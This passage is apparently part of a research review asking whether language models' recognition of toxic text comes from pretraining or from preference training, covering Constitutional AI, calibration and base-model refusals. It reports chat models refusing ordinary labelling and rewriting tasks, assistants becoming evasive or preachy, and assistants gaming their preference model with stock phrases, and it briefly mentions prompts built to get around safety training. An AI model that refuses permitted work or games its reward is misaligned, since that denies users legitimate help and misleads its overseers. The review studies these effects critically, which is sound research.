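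The program then calculated a score p for answer (A) with the self-diagnosis formula, using "A" and "B" in place of "Yes" and "No". If the model gives (A) a probability of 0.30 and (B) a probability of 0.10, then p is 0.75. Here, though, p became a training target for the preference model. Let r_A and r_B be the preference model's scores for the two answers. Training on p with the usual cross-entropy penalty minimises

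L = −p log σ(r_A − r_B) − (1 − p) log σ(r_B − r_A), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

For a single pair, the penalty is lowest when r_A − r_B = log(p / (1 − p)). This gap between the scores is about 1.1 for a label of 0.75 and zero for a label of 0.5.

Bai and colleagues call these probabilities "soft" labels and found that they worked much better than "hard" labels of 0 or 1. Suppose one pair contains a racist joke and a polite refusal, and another contains two refusals worded slightly differently. A feedback model might give the better answer 0.97 in the first pair and 0.52 in the second. Hard labels would turn both into 1, and the preference model would learn to prefer the better answer as strongly in the second pair as in the first, despite the trivial difference in wording.

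Choosing a principle at random for each pair made the preference model more robust than using the same principle throughout. One reason may be that a single wording can skew a base model's answers, as the prompting results in earlier sections suggest, while 16 wordings are unlikely to all skew them the same way.

### Why a base model can give useful probabilities

Soft labels are useful only if the model's probabilities match how often it is right. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tested this in Anthropic's pretrained models, with 800 million to 52 billion parameters, on questions that covered many subjects, including general knowledge, reasoning and reading comprehension. The largest models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions with lettered options. Calibration improved with model size and with solved examples in the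 prompt.

The format mattered a great deal. Kadavath and colleagues stress that the model must see all the options before choosing. Otherwise its probability is split among different wordings of the same answer, a problem Holtzman and colleagues described. The model also answers with a letter, which is a single token, so long answers are at no disadvantage. Calibration became much worse when the researchers replaced one option with "none of the above".

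Models trained with RLHF looked poorly calibrated at first, but a temperature adjustment largely corrected this on several tests. The adjustment divides the log-probabilities by a constant, which makes extreme probabilities less extreme without changing which option ranks first. If this is enough to fix the calibration, RLHF had mostly made the models overconfident rather than changed their choices.

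Other researchers found similar differences in Meta's models. In *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023), RLHF generally made the probabilities of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model less reliable. *Investigating Uncertainty Calibration of Aligned Language Models under the Multiple-Choice Setting* (2023) covers seven tasks, including toxicity detection on CivilComments. It compares pretrained Llama models with two families of chat models built from them, Vicuna and Llama 2 Chat, and treats the pretrained models as the well-calibrated ones. A base model therefore has an advantage as a source of soft labels, even if a chat model is easier to question.

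Unlike a quiz question, a judgment about harm has no agreed answer key. Bai and colleagues checked the feedback model's calibration on their own comparison test and found it reasonably good, meaning that the model's confidence roughly matched how often it agreed with the researchers. But they had written many of the test pairs to contain a clear difference. Each of the 182,831 training pairs came from one model answering the same prompt twice, and such answers are often similar, so calibration on the test may not carry over to the training pairs.

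### Written reasoning and the 40–60% limit

In another version of the method, the feedback model reasoned step by step before choosing. The researchers used the helpful-only RLHF model for this because it usually wrote better reasoning than the pretrained model. They rewrote the prompt as a conversation to suit the RLHF model and added several examples of reasoning they had written.

The reasoning created a new problem because it usually ended by naming the better answer. After writing that (B) is less harmful, a model will almost certainly continue with "(B)", even if the case was doubtful. The probability of the named option was therefore close to 1, and it reflected consistency with the previous sentence rather than how sure the model was about the harm.

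Without a limit on the probabilities, the final assistant learned to give more extreme responses. Bai and colleagues therefore raised every probability below 40% to 40% and lowered every probability above 60% to 60%. A looser limit of 20–80% had helped slightly, but the tighter one helped more.

Limiting the probabilities works because it shrinks the gap between the two answers' scores that minimises the preference model's penalty. That gap is about 3.9 for a label of 0.98, but only about 0.4 for a label of 0.60. But since nearly all the original probabilities were close to 0 or 1, nearly all the limited ones would have been exactly 0.40 or 0.60. These labels still showed which answer the judge preferred, but no longer showed how strongly, as the pretrained judge's labels did.

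### Poor critiques and better answers

Bai and colleagues looked through samples of the first-stage critiques from the 52-billion-parameter helpful-only model and found some reasonable criticism, but also much that was inaccurate or exaggerated.

One published example starts with a request for advice on stealing from a grocery store. The model's original answer recommended small items such as candy and batteries. The first critique correctly identified this as practical advice on committing a crime, and the first revision refused and suggested food banks instead. The second critique called that revision perfect. The third said the assistant should have mentioned that theft is illegal, although the revision it was criticising called stealing "unethical and illegal". The fourth said that talk of illegality might be too intense for young children.

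The first revision usually removed most of the harmful content from the original answer, and later revisions made small improvements. Harmlessness scores from a preference model trained on human labels rose with every revision, while scores for helpfulness alone fell. The researchers warn that these scores become less reliable at higher values.

"Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback" compared revisions written after a critique with revisions requested directly. Small models wrote less harmful revisions when they had written a critique first, but for large models the critique made no noticeable difference. The paper kept critiques in its main method because they might make the model's reasoning easier to inspect.

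If large models revise just as well without a critique, the critique contributes little to the revision. Many revision requests already guide the model by listing the kinds of content to remove, such as racist, sexist, toxic or illegal material. A model can respond with a polite refusal that would suit almost any harmful prompt, without identifying what was wrong with the first answer. Good revisions are therefore weaker evidence that a model recognises toxic text than correct choices between two specific answers.

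The better critiques show that the helpful-only model could often describe what was harmful about answers it had written, although Anthropic had not trained it on labels about harm. It could therefore recognise some harm that it did not avoid. It probably learned to do this in pretraining, but crowdworkers who compared answers for helpfulness may also have marked down rude ones, so preference training may have taught it something about toxic text too.

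### Did the labels produce a less harmful assistant?

Crowdworkers talked to the finished assistants and chose between pairs of replies. They judged the assistants trained with AI feedback to be significantly more harmless than both the first-stage model and the assistants trained with human feedback, including one trained on human labels for both helpfulness and harm. Written reasoning made the AI-feedback assistant slightly more harmless and perhaps slightly less helpful.

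This doesn't show that the base model's judgments were better than people's. When Anthropic collected the human labels about harm, its workers tended to reward evasive replies such as "I can't answer that". For the final comparison, the researchers told workers to prefer a reply that explained its objections if both replies were harmless. Some of the principles also discouraged preachy or overreactive answers. Models trained on the human labels therefore learned an older standard than the one workers applied in the final comparison.

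The researchers also trained a model to predict crowdworkers' ratings of harmfulness and applied it to answers to 64 held-out prompts. The helpful-only model became more harmful during training, while the assistants trained with AI feedback became less harmful. Since training on human helpfulness labels alone increased harmfulness, the improvement must have come from the revisions and the AI labels.

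Some assistants trained against the preference model for too long became overly harsh, or added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of their answers to harmful prompts. A preference model can reward such phrases if they usually appear in the less harmful answer, even when they have nothing to do with the harm.

### How much people still contributed

People wrote the principles, the solved examples and more than 42,000 of the harmful prompts, and supplied all 135,296 helpfulness comparisons. Bai and colleagues chose the principles in a fairly ad hoc way and revised some after seeing the assistant overreact, so they also used their own judgment to correct the results.

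But most of this input doesn't show which answers are harmful. The prompts contain people's requests, and the helpfulness labels reward compliance. The only information about harm that people gave the judge was 16 short principles and a small set of examples, perhaps a few pages of text. By Vergara-Browne and colleagues' measure, that text is a short program, and it replaced tens of thousands of human labels. This result fits the elicited account much better than the instilled one.

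The evidence also fits the intermediate account, because the principles did more than elicit a concept the model already had. They specified how the judge should treat a lecture, a joke or an evasive reply, which people had to decide. Changing the number of principles had no significant effect on how harmless the revisions were, which suggests that the general idea of harm didn't depend on any particular wording.

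### A single general principle

In *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023) tested how little guidance a judge needs. They replaced the detailed principles with nine questions that all expressed one idea, roughly "do what's best for humanity". One question was which response someone who "deeply loves humanity" would prefer. None mentioned toxicity, racism, insults or crime.

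The judge was a pretrained model with 175 billion parameters and no fine-tuning, so this is evidence about a base model, though its prompt included solved examples. A small helpful-only model wrote pairs of answers to 97,706 questions, and the judge chose one answer from each pair. The questions concerned traits such as a stated desire for power or self-preservation, and were not designed to provoke toxic answers.

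Kundu and colleagues trained preference models on these verdicts and tested them on 500 comparisons where four crowdworkers had agreed which answer was less harmful. The 175-billion-parameter version outperformed a preference model of the same size trained on human labels for helpfulness and harm. They found this surprising because their training data had not targeted ordinary harmfulness.

The result supports the elicited account. A phrase about the good of humanity contains almost no information about which remarks are offensive, so most of that information must have come from pretraining. It could have entered through the pretrained judge, which may have applied a broad idea of harm when it labelled the pairs, or through the preference model, also a large pretrained model, which may have generalised from answers about power to answers about insults. The accuracy figures are for the preference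 model, so they don't show how well the judge would have done on the 500 comparisons.

Another experiment suggests that some of the generalisation came from the preference model. The researchers wrote specific principles against five traits, including the desire for power and for self-replication, and trained a preference model only on labels about those traits. This model still judged ordinary harmlessness better than one trained on human helpfulness labels, though not as well as the one trained on the general principle.

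In the study, preference models trained on the general principle became good at detecting the targeted traits only at 175 billion parameters, while much smaller ones already did fairly well on ordinary harmlessness. The same 175-billion-parameter judge labelled the data for all of these models, so the results show how large a model had to be to learn from the labels, but not whether a smaller judge could have produced them.

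The researchers then used the preference models to train assistants with reinforcement learning. When the data included human helpfulness labels, crowdworkers rated the assistant trained on the general principle nearly as harmless as one trained on the original constitution. Without those labels, the assistant trained on the general principle became evasive after about 250 training steps. Both assistants started from a model that already had some RLHF for helpfulness, not from a base model.

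Kundu and colleagues consider it a serious problem to let a model decide what "good for humanity" means. They expect its interpretation to depend on culture, language and era, and presumably on the text in its pretraining data. Gopher's errors about Muslims and atheists, described earlier, illustrate the risk. A base model with the same associations would pass them on to the assistant through its labels, and a vague principle would do little to correct them.

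### Starting from a base model alone

Bai and colleagues expected that a pretrained model and extensive prompting could replace even the human labels for helpfulness, but they left this for later work. Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023) tried it with the base version of LLaMA 65B in *Principle-Driven Self-Alignment of Language Models from Scratch with Minimal Human Supervision*. They point out that their method, unlike the critiques in Constitutional AI, doesn't require a model that has already had some RLHF.

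To build the assistant Dromedary, researchers gave a base model 16 principles and five worked examples. For each new request, the model first wrote "internal thoughts" about which principles applied, and then an answer. If it identified the request as harmful, it could refuse and explain why. The researchers then fine-tuned the base model on these answers, leaving out the principles, examples and internal thoughts, so that it learned to answer the same way without them. A final step made its answers longer.

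The judge here was a base model, but it decided in advance which rule a request called for, rather than comparing two answers or criticising a finished one. This task combines recognising harmful requests with choosing how to respond, and it doesn't test whether the model can tell that a given text is toxic.

People wrote fewer than 300 lines for Dromedary's training, including 195 prompts used as starting points for generating requests. The principles and worked examples were about 1,700 tokens long. Sun and colleagues report that Dromedary did significantly better than OpenAI's Text-Davinci-003 on benchmarks in various settings, and that the fine-tuned model did better than the base model with the full prompt. No chatbot wrote Dromedary's training answers, so its refusals can't be copied from another model.

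However, only one of the study's 16 principles is directly about unethical or harmful requests. Most of the others cover things like reasoning, clarity and out-of-date knowledge. Its "red-teaming" examples are also not the usual attempts to provoke abuse, but questions a model can't answer reliably, such as those about future events or requiring legal expertise. The general benchmark results are therefore weak evidence that LLaMA recognised toxic text.

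A follow-up, *SALMON* (2023), is less useful for separating the effects of pretraining from those of human labels. It too began with a base model, LLaMA 2 70B, and used written principles to guide reinforcement learning. But its reward model also learned from 160,000 human comparisons of helpful and harmless answers in Anthropic's data, so any skill it had at judging harm could have come partly from those labels.

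### Small models as critics

Chacón Menke and Tan (2025), in *How Effective Is Constitutional AI in Small LLMs*, tried the critique-and-revision step with four newer models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, none of them a base model. Three were instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5. The fourth was a Llama base model that DeepSeek had trained further to imitate its reasoning model R1. The researchers first suppressed each model's refusals by removing one direction from its internal activity, a technique called abliteration. This imitates the helpful-only model in the original method, but it can't undo everything the models learned after pretraining.

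Each model answered 90 harmful requests, criticised its own answers and rewrote them. The two Llama-based models reduced harm the most. Gemma and Qwen often failed to identify harmful answers, and some of their critiques suggested ways to make those answers more effective. The ordinary Llama model often identified the problem but added a warning instead of removing the harmful content.

The models did better when they didn't have to write a critique. The researchers tested them on several benchmarks, two of which appear below, before and after suppressing refusals. In one, the model judges whether an action is morally wrong, and guessing scores about 50%. The other is a set of multiple-choice questions about offensive content.

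| Model | Moral judgment, before | Moral judgment, after | Offensiveness, before | Offensiveness, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.2% | 59.4% | 74.6% | 76.9% |
| R1-trained Llama 8B | 56.8% | 56.2% | 69.8% | 70.3% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 73.7% | 71.8% | 78.1% | 79.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 73.7% | 53.7% | 74.0% | 74.1% |

After a change that was only meant to stop refusals, Qwen's score on moral judgment fell almost to chance, while its score on offensiveness didn't change. Chacón Menke and Tan found that it now said "no" to almost every question about whether something was wrong, though it could still pick out harmful situations when it had several options to choose from. This is the same kind of bias towards one answer that lowered base models' scores on yes/no tests.

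The study supports the original method's choice of format. Asking a model to pick between lettered options can reveal that it recognises harm, even when its yes/no answers or open-ended critiques don't. The study doesn't show where this recognition came from, since all four models had further training after pretraining.

Newer base models would make a better test. Researchers could give the base versions of Llama 3 or Olmo 3 the questions that Bai and colleagues published for their comparison, identification and classification tests, with the same principles and examples. A high score would need careful interpretation, though, because web text from after 2022 probably includes many chatbot refusals and perhaps the test questions themselves. A recent base model may therefore have learned some of its judgments from the output of preference-trained models.

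## Comparing the same model before and after preference training

The most direct way to find out what preference training adds is to test the same model on the same texts before and after it. Several studies make similar comparisons, but none seems to separate the effect of preference training on recognising toxic text from the effect of instruction tuning.

### What a decisive comparison would need

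A decisive comparison needs a checkpoint saved after every stage of training, which Olmo 3 has. Comparing its instruction-tuned checkpoint with its DPO checkpoint would isolate the effect of preference training, which a comparison between a base model and a finished chatbot mixes with the effects of the other later stages.

Researchers should test all the checkpoints on the same human-labelled comments, including borderline ones, but choose prompts for each checkpoint separately, as described earlier. A base model may need worked examples and the words "Question:" and "Answer:", while a chatbot needs its own chat format. Researchers should compare the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" even when the chatbot would refuse to answer.

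A study should test refusal separately from recognition, using both harmful requests and harmless requests that sound alarming. The invented figures below show why it should also report the two results separately.

| Checkpoint | AUC | Toxic texts caught | Harmless texts flagged | Harmful requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-tuned | 0.85 | 60% | 11% | 40% |
| Preference-trained, outcome A | 0.85 | 80% | 27% | 90% |
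| Preference-trained, outcome B | 0.95 | 85% | 10% | 90% |

Under outcome A, preference training has made the model more likely to call a text toxic and much more likely to refuse, but no better at telling toxic texts from harmless ones, as the elicited account predicts. Under outcome B, the model has become better at telling them apart, which is what the instilled account predicts. If a study reported only how many toxic texts the model caught and how many requests it refused, readers could hardly distinguish the two outcomes.

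### Self-diagnosis in Llama 2 and its chat versions

The closest published comparison is in an appendix to Yi, Wang and colleagues (2024), *Fine-Grained Detoxification via Instance-Level Prefixes for Large Language Models*. Their method for reducing toxic output relies on self-diagnosis, so they checked how well self-diagnosis worked in three related models with 7 billion parameters: the base version of Llama 2, Llama 2 Chat, and Vicuna 1.5. Meta trained Llama 2 Chat with RLHF. Vicuna had no RLHF of its own, but another team made it by tuning Llama 2 on people's conversations with ChatGPT, which had been trained with RLHF.

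The models answered questions from FFT, a dataset that uses prompts designed to get around a chatbot's safety training. Each model then judged replies, apparently its own, for "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable language" and other attributes. The correct labels came from two automatic classifiers. Llama Guard judged each reply together with the question, and Perspective judged the reply alone. The table shows the main results.

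| Labels | Measure | Llama 2 base | Llama 2 Chat | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard, general toxicity | Accuracy | 0.59 | 0.37 | 0.71 |
| Llama Guard, general toxicity | Correlation | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.47 |
| Perspective, general toxicity | Accuracy | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Perspective, general toxicity | Correlation | 0.16 | 0.23 | 0.32 |
| Perspective, identity attacks | Accuracy | 0.88 | 0.59 | 0.92 |
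| Perspective, identity attacks | Correlation | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| Perspective, insults | Accuracy | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Perspective, insults | Correlation | 0.23 | 0.26 | 0.34 |

The lower score after Meta's tuning in the first row could reflect a difference in the texts judged rather than damaged recognition, if each model judged its own replies. In the paper's main experiment, Llama Guard classified 58.4% of the base model's exchanges as toxic, compared with 27.6% of Llama 2 Chat's and 50.2% of Vicuna's. If the self-diagnosis samples had a similar mix, a program that always answered "Yes" would have scored 0.58 on the base model's replies, so the base model's score of 0.59 would not be evidence of recognition.

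Llama 2 Chat scored 0.37. Since 27.6% of its exchanges were toxic, it must have wrongly flagged at least 49% of the harmless ones, and 87% if it caught every toxic one. The score is also surprisingly low for a test with 1,500 separate validation examples. A threshold high enough to flag nothing would have scored about 0.72, so the researchers can't have chosen the most accurate threshold for these labels.

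The labels also don't quite match the question, which is about rude language. Replying "Yes, this is common sense" to a question about whether disabled people are a burden is hateful, but it contains no rude words. Llama Guard could reasonably flag that exchange even though a model asked about rude language could reasonably answer "No". Yi and colleagues also suspect that style partly affects Llama Guard's labels.

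The Perspective rows are more informative. On general toxicity, identity attacks and insults, Llama 2 Chat was less accurate than the base model, but its scores correlated slightly better with Perspective's. Across all six attributes, the average correlation was 0.18 for the base model, 0.23 for Llama 2 Chat and 0.30 for Vicuna. Llama 2 Chat seems to have ranked replies about as well as the base model but with a worse threshold, much as in outcome A. But all these correlations are weak, and differences in the texts could explain the gaps between them.

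Vicuna did best on most measures without any preference training of its own. If the improvement over the base model is real, learning to answer questions may have been enough to produce it. Instruction tuning also raised recognition scores in the SLUNG experiments described earlier. Neither result shows what preference training would add afterwards.

### Following refusals from stage to stage

Zahraei, Tur and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Veto*, separated the training stages, but on a different subject. They asked 26 models questions from surveys of values in the Middle East and North Africa and compared the answers with those of people in each country. A score of 1 means a model's answer matches the national average, and 0 means it is as far from that average as the scale allows. Of the 864 questions, 29 concerned subjects that safety training often targets, such as homosexuality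 and domestic violence.

The results for the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 on these sensitive questions were:

| Checkpoint | Questions refused | Score on questions answered |
|---|---|---|
| After instruction tuning | 9.3% | 0.599 |
| After DPO | 18.6% | 0.670 |
| After final reinforcement learning | 35.7% | 0.667 |

Refusals nearly quadrupled while the score on the remaining answers did not fall, so the later training doesn't appear to have erased the model's knowledge of public opinion. The elicited account predicts the same pattern for toxic text. But the set of answered questions shrank at each stage. The score could have held steady even as the model's knowledge got worse, if the model increasingly refused the questions it would have got wrong.

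Zahraei and colleagues partly dealt with this by examining the refused questions too. When a model began a refusal, they used its probabilities for the permitted answers to work out what it would have said. Averaged over all the models, these hidden answers scored 0.718, against 0.690 for the answers given openly. This average gap is small and did not hold up on a wider set of 222 sensitive questions. Still, the same technique would let researchers measure recognition in a chatbot that refuses to label abuse.

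DPO, a form of preference training, raised Olmo 3's refusals by 9 percentage points. The final training stage raised them by 17, although it mostly rewards correct answers to checkable tasks. Someone comparing the base model with the finished chatbot could therefore wrongly credit preference training with most of the refusals.

A model can refuse more prompts without getting better at telling harmful ones from benign ones. In *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal*, Zbib and Bazzi (2026) tuned five models that handle Arabic and measured how often they refused each kind of prompt. Models tuned only on examples of refusal refused nearly everything. Selected versions tuned on a mixture of examples refused about 90% to 93% of harmful prompts, but also 14% to 23% of benign ones. The effect of DPO on the two rates varied by model, so it was not a reliable improvement.

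Fewer refusals can be misleading too. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (Frank, 2026) examined how models answer questions about subjects that are politically sensitive in China. Within one model family, refusals fell to zero over three generations while the models increasingly steered their answers towards a particular narrative.

How much toxic text a model produces can't replace either measure, because it doesn't show whether the model can label that text as toxic. Toxic output fell after tuning in the four models that Hawkins and colleagues tested, while *More RLHF, More Trust?* (2024) found only small, non-significant changes at each stage.

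### False alarms and overconfidence in chat models

Llama 2 Chat's tendency to label harmless text as abusive also appears in tests with human-written posts. *Don't Go To Extremes* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2024) tested the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat, Mixtral 8x7B and GPT-3.5 on implicit hate speech, which expresses hostility indirectly. The tests used three datasets, with six worked examples in each prompt, and compared five kinds of prompt, including a plain yes/no question, a choice between lettered answers and a request for an explanation.

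On the SBIC and Latent Hatred datasets, Llama 2 Chat and Mixtral usually had higher recall than precision, so they flagged more texts as hateful than actually were. With a fill-in-the-blank prompt, the gap for Llama 2 Chat ranged from 12 to 33 percentage points across the three datasets. Mixtral's gap on Latent Hatred was between 20 and 50 points with every prompt. Asking Llama 2 Chat to explain its answer produced the best balance between recall and precision.

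Zhang and colleagues trace the false alarms to harmless texts that mention both a vulnerable group and an unpleasant subject, such as a news headline about vandals who targeted the home of black women in Maryland. The harmless statements in ToxiGen don't combine the two, and the models did not show the same excess of false alarms on them. This fits Llama 2 Chat's poor accuracy on identity attacks in the self-diagnosis test.

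Without a test of the base version of Llama 2 on the same posts, nobody can tell how many of Llama 2 Chat's false alarms came from pretraining. Preference training may have contributed, since a company may prefer a cautious chatbot, but GPT-3.5 had also been through RLHF and, if anything, flagged slightly too few texts. Gopher, a base model, scored harmless comments about Muslims too high for toxicity, and GPT-3 called most comments sexist in an early zero-shot test.

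The study also measured calibration. Llama 2 Chat's token probabilities were mostly above 0.9, even on datasets where it was often wrong. The average gap between its confidence and accuracy was 0.154 on Latent Hatred, 0.094 on SBIC and 0.041 on ToxiGen. Its confidence hardly varied with the difficulty of the dataset, so it looked well calibrated only where the task was easy.

The study's AUC figures for the same three datasets, 0.637, 0.749 and 0.889, measure how often Llama 2 Chat was less confident in a wrong verdict than in a right one, not how well it recognised toxic text. A model could rank toxic texts above harmless ones very well and still score low on this measure.

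At least for calibration, there are before-and-after comparisons, and those in the previous section suggest that later training worsens it, mostly by making models overconfident. But most of Anthropic's tests weren't about harm, and the comparison of Llama models that included CivilComments doesn't separate instruction tuning from preference training.

### When a chat model refuses to take the test

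Some chat models refuse to label abusive text. *Crowd-Calibrator* (2024) reports that researchers tried to classify hate speech with the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat but gave up because the model refused. If such refusals were scored as wrong answers, the model would appear unable to recognise hate speech. Yet Zhang and colleagues obtained usable labels from a model of the same name and size, using a fixed answer format and worked examples. *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence to Combat Online Hate* (2024) also reports accuracy and F1 of 80% to 90% for Llama 2, with weaker results on texts that weren't hateful. The prompt evidently affects both whether the model answers and how accurate its answers are.

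Models can also refuse to help a user make a message less abusive. Khondaker, Abdul-Mageed and Lakshmanan (2024), in *A Framework for Detoxification with Explanations*, asked models to rewrite toxic posts from several platforms while keeping their meaning. Llama 2 Chat, Vicuna and Alpaca (another model tuned to follow instructions) often gave a generic reply that they couldn't help because the text was inappropriate.

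Refusals can make a non-toxicity score misleading, because a refusal is polite but preserves nothing of the original message. A classifier judged 97.9% of Llama 2 Chat's outputs non-toxic, compared with 95.9% for a Llama 2 model that the researchers had trained for the task. But Llama 2 Chat scored only 11.4 out of 100 on BLEU, which measures overlap in wording, while the specialised model scored 59.3.

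A model that calls a post inappropriate may well have recognised the abuse, but it could also be reacting to a swear word or to the word "toxic" in the instructions. To find out, researchers would have to check whether the model also refuses to rewrite harmless posts. Preference training alone can't explain the refusals, because Alpaca and Vicuna had none of their own. They probably learned to refuse by imitating answers from OpenAI's models.

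### Using refusals to detect toxic text

If a chat model refuses mainly when it sees abuse, its refusals can serve as labels. *Is GPT-4o mini Blinded by its Own Safety Filters?* (2025) uses this idea to fill gaps in its data where the model's safety filter blocked an answer about a meme. It applies a rule based on the assumption that the filter reacts to hate speech.

In *Optimus*, Cheruvu, Kanchi and colleagues (2026) built a refusal-based classifier to find toxic conversations in the data that companies use to customise chatbots. They show Llama 2 Chat a conversation and ask whether it would be safe to write the next turn. They then compare the probabilities of "yes" and "no", average the results over ten wordings of the prompt, and label the conversation toxic if "no" gets at least 0.5. They call this the "Refusal approach", although the model doesn't have to refuse anything. The calculation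 is the same as in self-diagnosis, but the question is about safety instead of rudeness.

The researchers tested it on two groups of conversations. The "offensive" group had 12,000 toxic examples, including insults, threats and hate speech. The "specialised" group had 2,200 in which the reply agreed with a toxic remark, expressed a biased opinion or overlooked signs that someone was at risk. Each group also had as many non-toxic conversations as toxic ones. The best Llama 2 Chat model for each group reached an F1 of 91.2% on the offensive conversations and 89.4% on the specialised ones, an average of 90.3%. OpenAI's moderation service averaged 74.5% and Perspective 70%. Llama 2 Chat also beat several families of instruction-tuned models, including Vicuna.

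The test probably overstates how well the method works. All the non-toxic conversations came from PersonaChat, in which paid workers chatted as invented characters, while the toxic ones came from other sources, including Reddit and attempts to provoke chatbots. A classifier could therefore do well by detecting the difference in style. PersonaChat's friendly small talk also contains few of the news reports and mentions of minorities that Llama 2 Chat wrongly flagged as toxic elsewhere. Perspective was at a further disadvantage because its definition of toxicity doesn't cover replies that overlook someone's distress, and it caught only 19.7% of them.

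Cheruvu and colleagues conclude that the approach works best with models that have had safety training. That may be true for this prompt, since a model trained to refuse has practice in deciding whether to continue. But their comparison doesn't include the base version of Llama 2, so we can't tell whether safety training improved recognition or made it easier to elicit with a question about safety. Yi and colleagues asked about rude language instead, and Vicuna did much better than Llama 2 Chat. The two studies rank the models in opposite orders, so differences in the question and the texts seem to matter at least as much as the type of training.

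### Refusals in base models

A 2024 experiment complicates the common view that later training adds refusal, a view shared even by people who think recognition comes from pretraining. Researchers gave 100 harmful instructions from the JailbreakBench benchmark, and some harmless instructions, to three pairs of base and chat models: Qwen 1.5 0.5B and its chat version, Gemma 2 9B and its instruction-tuned version, and LLaMA 1 7B and an early version of Vicuna. A program counted an answer as a refusal if it started with a common phrase such as "I cannot" or "I'm sorry".

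| Models | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 48% | 3% |
| Chat | 90% | 3% |

These are averages over the three models. The researchers warn that small changes to a prompt can greatly change what a base model writes. They presented each instruction as a user's message to an assistant, in a format the base model could handle. For LLaMA 1, they left out the usual description of a helpful and polite assistant so that the description couldn't lead the model to refuse.

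The base models refused 48% of harmful requests but only 3% of harmless ones. Models that refused at random would have refused both at the same rate, so these models must have distinguished between them. If a refusal counts as classifying a request as harmful, the base models were right about 72.5% of the time on a balanced test and the chat models 93.5%. The base models could still have relied on wording alone, because requests for help with crimes use different words from ordinary requests. These results also concern harmful requests rather than toxic text.

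The chat models refused no more harmless requests than the base models did, so a lower threshold for refusing can't by itself explain why they refused more harmful ones. They may have become better at recognising harm, but a base model that recognised every harmful request and acted as a careful assistant only half the time would produce the same 48%. LLaMA 1 sometimes just repeated the instruction, which suggests that at least some of its failures to refuse came from not acting as an assistant.

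In Qwen and Gemma, the base and chat versions appeared to share an internal mechanism for refusal, which tuning had strengthened. The third pair, LLaMA 1 and its tuned version Vicuna, changed differently. LLaMA 1 refused about half of the harmful requests. Its refusals were short and blunt, while Vicuna's were long and moralising. When the researchers artificially increased refusals in LLaMA 1, it often responded that it did not understand the request or could not carry it out. Tests of LLaMA 1's internal activity suggested that tuning had given Vicuna additional or different mechanisms for refusal.

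LLaMA 1 was also the only one of the three whose web data all came from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The shared mechanisms in Qwen and Gemma might therefore come from chatbot text in their pretraining data. LLaMA 1 might also differ because it is a weaker model, as the researchers acknowledge, and one model can't settle the question. Comparing LLaMA 1 with Vicuna doesn't isolate preference training either, because Vicuna's developers tuned it on conversations with ChatGPT without a preference stage of their own.

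### Chatbot text in pretraining data

The main objection to treating these refusals as a product of pretraining is that a recent "base" model may have learned them from chatbot conversations. People have posted huge numbers of these conversations online since late 2022, and a web crawl will collect some of them. A model trained to predict them learns how a preference-trained assistant responds to a request for bomb-making instructions.

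Developers also add such material on purpose. Alibaba has said that it used earlier Qwen models to generate some of Qwen 2's pretraining data, and that it included instruction data to help the model follow instructions. It hasn't documented Qwen 1.5 as fully, but many suspect it was trained similarly. Google filtered Gemma 2's pretraining data to reduce unsafe text. Filtering might encourage refusals even without chatbot conversations in the data, because removing pages where someone complies with a harmful request leaves a larger share where someone refuses.

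One reply is that older models also refuse. Researchers found refusals in LLaMA 1 and in the base version of Llama 2 7B, whose pretraining data end in September 2022. Pythia 12B, trained on a dataset that predates ChatGPT, refused 13% of the same harmful requests, though many of its other answers were nonsense. At least one critic who had blamed the refusals on filtering and synthetic data partly withdrew the objection because of the LLaMA 1 result.

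Another reply is that models could learn to refuse from ordinary online text, where people often write that they are sorry but can't help, usually because they don't know how. This would explain why so many of the older models' refusals are claims of ignorance. The role in the prompt also matters, because a base model predicts what the next speaker would say, and in most stories and transcripts an "assistant" has more scruples than a henchman.

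If a base model's training text includes an assistant's refusals, learning to predict them is close to instruction tuning on them, so the model is a poor baseline for a before-and-after comparison. Some defenders of the term "base model" add that these models still learn only by predicting the next token, whatever the text, which is a fair description of the training method but doesn't answer this objection.

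Contamination probably explains some of the form and frequency of refusals in recent base models, since Qwen and Gemma often refused like a chatbot and LLaMA 1 did not. But it can't explain why GPT-2, T5, Gopher and MT-NLG all showed some ability to recognise toxic text in tests from 2021, before there were any ChatGPT conversations to learn from.

Researchers planning a new comparison face a trade-off between Pythia and Olmo 3. Pythia is free of ChatGPT's influence but struggles to answer questions. Olmo 3 is far more capable, but its base training included instruction data, which makes it a less suitable choice. Researchers could search Olmo 3's public data for refusals and conversations about toxic language, or train a version without them.

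### Safety from a few examples

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) argued in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* that if a base model already has what it needs to behave safely, a prompt should bring this out without any training. They first had tuned models write answers and checked how highly the base version ranked each token the tuned model chose. The two versions behaved almost identically at most positions. They differed mainly in style, including transitional phrases and safety disclaimers.

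They then tried to get the same behaviour from base models with URIAL, a method that puts a general instruction and as few as three fixed example answers before each request, without changing the weights. In an evaluation that covered both safety and helpfulness, base models with this prompt matched or surpassed some versions trained with instruction tuning alone or with instruction tuning and RLHF.

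The token comparison is weaker evidence than it seems, because a change that affects few tokens can still be the one that matters most for safety. Suppose a tuned model answers a harmful request with a 100-token refusal, and the base model would have chosen differently only for the first three tokens. The two models agree at 97% of positions, because both can predict the rest after "I can't help". But those three tokens determine whether the user gets a refusal or instructions for a crime.

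The prompting result is more convincing. Given the same three examples each time, the model answers ordinary questions helpfully and harmful ones safely, so it must be able to tell them apart. Three examples are far too few to teach it what counts as harmful in general, but they can show it how to respond to harm it already recognises.

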